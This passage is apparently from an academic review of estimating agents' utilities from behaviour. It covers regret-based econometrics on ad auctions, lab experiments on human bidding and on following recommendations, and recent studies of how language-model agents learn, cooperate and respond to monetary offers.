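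Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertisers on Microsoft's Bing over one week. All nine changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that they used bidding software. For each advertisement, the researchers found the value per click that minimised relative regret, which is the share of the best fixed bid's earnings that the advertiser missed. This minimum was practically zero or negative in about 30 per cent of cases and spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent in the rest. The researchers interpret the high figures as a sign that the advertisers were still learning.

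These figures understate the advertisers' regret, because the method picks whichever value makes the bids look best. An advertiser whose true value differed from the one picked had higher regret. We can't tell from the data how often this happened, since only the advertisers know their values.

### Bidders whose values the experimenters set

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on people to whom they had assigned values. In each of 24 sessions, five people bid for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second. Their values were 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. Half the sessions used the generalized second-price auction (GSP), the type that Bing used. The other half used the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction (VCG), in which bidding one's true value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the other bidders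 do. Half the bidders knew their value, and the rest had to work it out from their earnings.

The bidders learned, as their regret fell between the first and last thirds of the session. In the second half, they missed 10 to 20 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. But they never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as time went on. This happened even in the VCG auctions with known values, where they only had to enter one number and keep it.

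Regret also depended on the value a bidder was assigned. Bidders with the highest value missed out on less than 6 per cent of their best possible earnings, while those with the lowest value missed out on more than half. The low-value bidders bid too much, apparently because bidding sensibly meant ending up in the worst position. In the GSP auctions, the method of Nekipelov and colleagues estimated their values at 137 per cent of the assigned values on average. But if these bidders also enjoyed winning, which the experimenters could not control, the estimates may describe what they wanted better than the assigned values do.

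Across all bidders, assuming low regret gave about the same accuracy as assuming equilibrium. In the VCG auctions, the typical error was 23 per cent of the true value for both methods. In the GSP auctions, it was 26 per cent with low regret and 29 or 31 per cent with equilibrium, depending on which of two versions of equilibrium was assumed.

### Allowing for human error

Regret often rises faster on one side of the lowest-regret value than on the other. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, use this asymmetry to correct for people's mistakes. They average all candidate values, with weights proportional to exp(−λ × regret per round), instead of picking the value with the lowest regret. This applies the idea behind quantal response to a whole sequence of actions rather than to a single choice.

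Their example comes from an experiment by Selten and Chmura in which people played a two-player game for 200 rounds. The observer has to estimate x in the row player's payoffs, shown below.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | x | 0 |
| Row plays down | 9 | 10 |

In one session the column players chose left 68 per cent of the time. If the row players were in equilibrium, and so indifferent between up and down, x would be 13.7. The whole number with the lowest regret is 13, but regret rises much more steeply above 13 than below it. Quantal regret with λ = 3 takes this into account and gives 10.2, compared with the true value of 10.

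The row players' mistakes were small by the standards of the no-regret theorems. At the true value, their regret was about 0.33 per round on a scale from 0 to 10. Over 200 rounds, this fits within a limit of C√T with C at about 0.5. Even so, these mistakes were enough to throw the equilibrium and lowest-regret estimates off by 3 or more, about a third of the true value. Similarly, in the worst-case proof for no-regret agents, an agent loses little by acting on slightly wrong utilities.

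Across all 108 sessions of Selten and Chmura's experiment, the typical error was 3.4 for equilibrium, 3.3 for lowest regret and 2.3 for quantal regret. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) used the same data to test four other methods, based on equilibrium models that allow for human behaviour. Quantal regret was also more accurate than these four.

The next table gives the results for the advertising auctions, in coins. The last row is an added benchmark that uses the average assigned value, 33, as the estimate for everyone, regardless of their bids.

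| Method | Typical error, VCG | Within 6 coins, VCG | Typical error, GSP | Within 6 coins, GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.5 | 62% | 9.7 or 9.9 | 48% or 42% |
| Lowest regret | 6.3 | 63% | 8.0 | 57% |
| Quantal regret | 4.2 | 82% | 5.1 | 82% |
| Always guess 33 | 8.5 | 60% | 8.5 | 60% |

In the GSP auctions, both equilibrium methods do worse than the constant guess, lowest regret does barely better, and quantal regret does clearly better. Part of quantal regret's advantage may come from averaging, which pulls every estimate towards the middle of the candidate values, near where the true values may happen to lie. Nisan and Noti report that changing the range of candidates made little difference in the two-player games.

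### Whether people follow recommendations

Several of the methods for learning and steering rely on agents responding to private recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested whether people do this in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, with 192 subjects playing a game much like the one at the bridge. Both players earned 7 points if both waited and 0 if both went. If only one went, that player earned 9 and the other 3. Each subject played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents, and the experimenters paid out one round of each kind at a dollar a point.

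Before the rounds with recommendations, the experimenters announced the probability of each pair of recommendations. They compared four such distributions, one per group of subjects. Three were correlated equilibria, so a subject who expected the others to obey did best by obeying too. Under the fourth, called "very good", both players usually received a recommendation to wait, and a subject who expected the others to obey did better by going.

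| Recommendations | Both go, one goes, both wait | Followed | Followed if players ignored them | Average earnings | Earnings if all obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0%, 67%, 33% | 73% | 53% | 5.44 | 6.33 |
| Nash | 0%, 100%, 0% | 67% | 50% | 5.65 | 6.00 |
| Bad | 20%, 80%, 0% | 54% | 48% | 5.18 | 4.80 |
| Very good | 0%, 20%, 80% | 60% | 58% | 5.35 | 6.80 |
| None | | | | 5.39 | |

The fourth column is based on the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each player goes 40 per cent of the time. Without recommendations, the subjects' choices were close to this on average. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people follow recommendations only if these form a correlated equilibrium and would earn the players more than they could get without them. A principal therefore can't count on people to follow recommendations just because they form a correlated equilibrium.

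Even the good recommendations raised average earnings by only 0.06, because one subject's disobedience also hurts the other. If others followed the good recommendations 73 per cent of the time, a subject told to go lost about 0.7 on average by waiting, and one told to wait lost about 0.5 by going.

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, attribute such disobedience to people not trusting each other to obey. In their version of the game, subjects followed recommendations about 80 per cent of the time. When the opponent was a robot that always obeyed, they followed recommendations closely enough to bring about the correlated equilibrium. They also did so when another person received the robot's earnings, so the subjects weren't disobeying out of concern for how much the other player earned.

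These results count against the method of Alanqary and colleagues, which learns from agents' responses to recommendations without paying them. It assumes that agents expect everyone else to obey and never switch from the recommended action to a worse one. Under those assumptions, every subject would have followed the good, Nash and bad recommendations every time. In the "very good" treatment, the assumptions imply that subjects told to wait would often have gone, because going was better by 1.4 if the others obeyed. They went 39 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have with no advice.

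The methods that combine signals with payments rely less on trust. If payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1, a payment of 2 would be 18 dollars a round in this experiment, which would make obeying the best choice whatever the other player did. But the agent under study still has to believe that the others will respond to their payments. The robot experiment suggests that telling each agent how much the others would gain by obeying would help.

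### Regret in language models

A language model can act as an agent if each prompt describes the available actions and what happened in earlier rounds. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to measure the regret of such agents, in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* They mainly tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, now old models, on random losses, losses that followed a trend, and repeated games with two to four players. After each round, they told the models how much every action would have lost, but they didn't tell them how to use this history or ask them to minimize regret.

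In most cases, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and sometimes it was lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. When the researchers asked for explanations, the models' answers described adding up or averaging past results and choosing partly at random. Park and colleagues show that training a model on the decisions of people who make quantal responses could produce this behaviour. A quantal response to the total of past losses is a well-known no-regret method.

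The theorems about paying agents require more than regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. In runs of 500 rounds with random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as T^0.85. If an agent's regret may grow that fast, the earlier worst-case argument gives a lower bound of 2 × 10¹¹ rounds for a precision of 0.01, compared with 2,500 if regret grows as T^0.5. The fitted exponents are probably too high, since a standard algorithm with a proven √T guarantee had a fitted exponent of about 0.6 in the same test.

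The tests also can't rule out regret that grows in proportion to T. One test checks whether average regret falls in more than half of the rounds. An agent with a total regret of 0.2T + √T would pass because its average regret falls in every round, even though that average never drops below 0.2.

GPT-4 failed when the losses responded to its choices. In one test, the researchers looked at the model's probabilities, then gave a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. They could not reject the hypothesis that regret grew in proportion to T. This matters for a principal because the zero-sum method also works against the agent, lowering the payment for whatever it plays, though in much smaller steps. Park and colleagues fixed such failures by training models directly to reduce regret, so developers can build agents that meet the assumption better than general-purpose models do.

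Later studies use bandit problems, in which an agent learns only what its chosen option earned. *TextBandit* (2025) gave four small open models feedback in words. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 cut its regret quickly, but the 8-billion-parameter version didn't, so a larger model isn't always a better learner.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) varied the names of the options. Helpful names point to the best option, and misleading names point to a worse one. The table gives average results after nine turns with three options. Regret is on a scale from 0 to 1.

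| Model | Regret, helpful names | Regret, misleading names | Options tried, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 1.5 |

With five options and misleading names, Qwen3-32B tried 1.1 of them on average and had a regret of 0.97. It evidently gave the names more weight than the chance of finding a better option. Nine turns are too few to show how regret grows in the long run, and none of the three is a frontier model. Still, the names affected these models' choices, while the theorems treat actions as mere labels. A principal who only observed the choices might conclude that the model assigned low utility to an option it had never tried. The zero-sum method keeps raising the payment for an untried action, so it would correct this mistake if the model responded to the payments.

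### Cooperation between language models

Agents that cooperate can have high regret without making any mistake. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that language models tend to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium when the prompt describes several rounds and the game isn't zero-sum. At the bridge, two cooperating drivers might both wait every time, although each could gain 0.1 by going. Each driver's regret would grow by 0.1 per round and exceed √T after 100 rounds. A principal that assumed low regret would wrongly conclude that the drivers preferred waiting.

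*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, language models that infer their opponents' strategies and plan ahead eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Such an equilibrium can include lasting cooperation that agents sustain by threatening to end it, so the two papers are compatible even though they seem to conflict. Both suggest that capable models may violate the no-regret assumption because they plan for future rounds.

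Instructions make a large difference. Yao and colleagues report that most models can play a best response to a given utility function when explicitly prompted to. With agents instructed this way, a principal could use the faster methods for exact agents, but it would learn the utility function in the prompt.

### Language models and money

*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) comes closer to a payment search. It offered six language models between 0.10 and 1,000 euros, in 100 steps, to accept a longer wait, a longer walk, hunger or pain on a user's behalf, and measured how often each model accepted.

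The models valued the same inconvenience very differently, which is no problem for a principal, but the irregularities in their answers are more serious. In at least one scenario, every model tended to reject or undervalue money that came with no inconvenience. Some models also became suddenly less willing to accept exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 euros than nearby amounts.

A binary search assumes that an agent who refuses one payment would also refuse any smaller one. Suppose a model would accept anything from 6 euros up, except exactly 10. A principal searching between 0 and 20 euros would start at 10, get a refusal, and end up with an estimate just above 10. Testing many different amounts, and avoiding round ones, would protect against this.

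Another approach is to fit a logit model to many choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model acting as a travel assistant. If a sea view raises the log odds of choosing a room by 0.6 and each extra euro lowers them by 0.03, the implied value of the view is 0.6/0.03 = 20 euros. The precision λ multiplies both numbers and cancels in the division, so the observer doesn't need to know it. However, a smooth logit curve would average over jumps like those at round amounts. The paper compares its estimates with human values from the economics literature only to make their size easier to interpret, and doesn't treat the human values as the right answer for a model.

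Consistent choices between outcomes also don't guarantee that a promised outcome will work as an incentive. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had various models choose between pairs of outcomes, then promised them these outcomes for good work on essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. No model reliably did better work for outcomes it had chosen. The models could have done better, because urging them to try harder or asking them to play a suitable role did change the quality of their work.

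The assumption that payments add to an action's utility might therefore hold when a model chooses between A and B but fail when the action is working harder. If a principal offered such a model more and more for careful work and saw no improvement, it would conclude that the model found the work extremely unpleasant, even though the payment might have had no effect.

### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

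In both the laboratory and field studies, people reduced their regret but did not eliminate it. In Nisan and Noti's experiment, bidders missed 10 to 20 per cent of their best possible earnings. If the remaining 70 per cent of the Bing advertisements had an average regret of about 20 per cent, the average over all the advertisements was roughly 14 per cent. But the Bing figure is the lowest regret that any possible value would give, while the laboratory figure uses the bidders' true values, so the advertisers may have done worse than the comparison suggests.

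The studies differ on whether agents can match or beat the best fixed action. Some of the Bing advertisements had zero or negative regret, and so did GPT-4 in some games, but none of the 60 people in Nisan and Noti's GSP auctions did. Software that changes bids several times an hour may take advantage of changing conditions better than a person can in 25 minutes. The Bing result could also come partly from the researchers choosing the value after seeing the bids.

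People and language models err in different ways, so a correction that works for one may not work for the other. The low-value bidders wanted to win too much, and subjects in the recommendation experiments trusted each other too little. The models' errors depended on option names, round numbers and the wording of prompts.

Field data rarely include the true utilities, so they can show whether a utility function fits the behaviour but not whether it is correct. This matters because methods that looked reasonable on Bing's data were off by about a quarter when Nisan and Noti could check them in the laboratory. Language models would make such checks easier. An experimenter can write a utility function into the prompt, let a second program act as the principal, and compare its estimate with the original. None of the experiments described here does this, with either people or models. They measure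 regret, obedience or responses to prices separately, but a principal using the full method would need the assumptions about all three to hold at once for many thousands of rounds.
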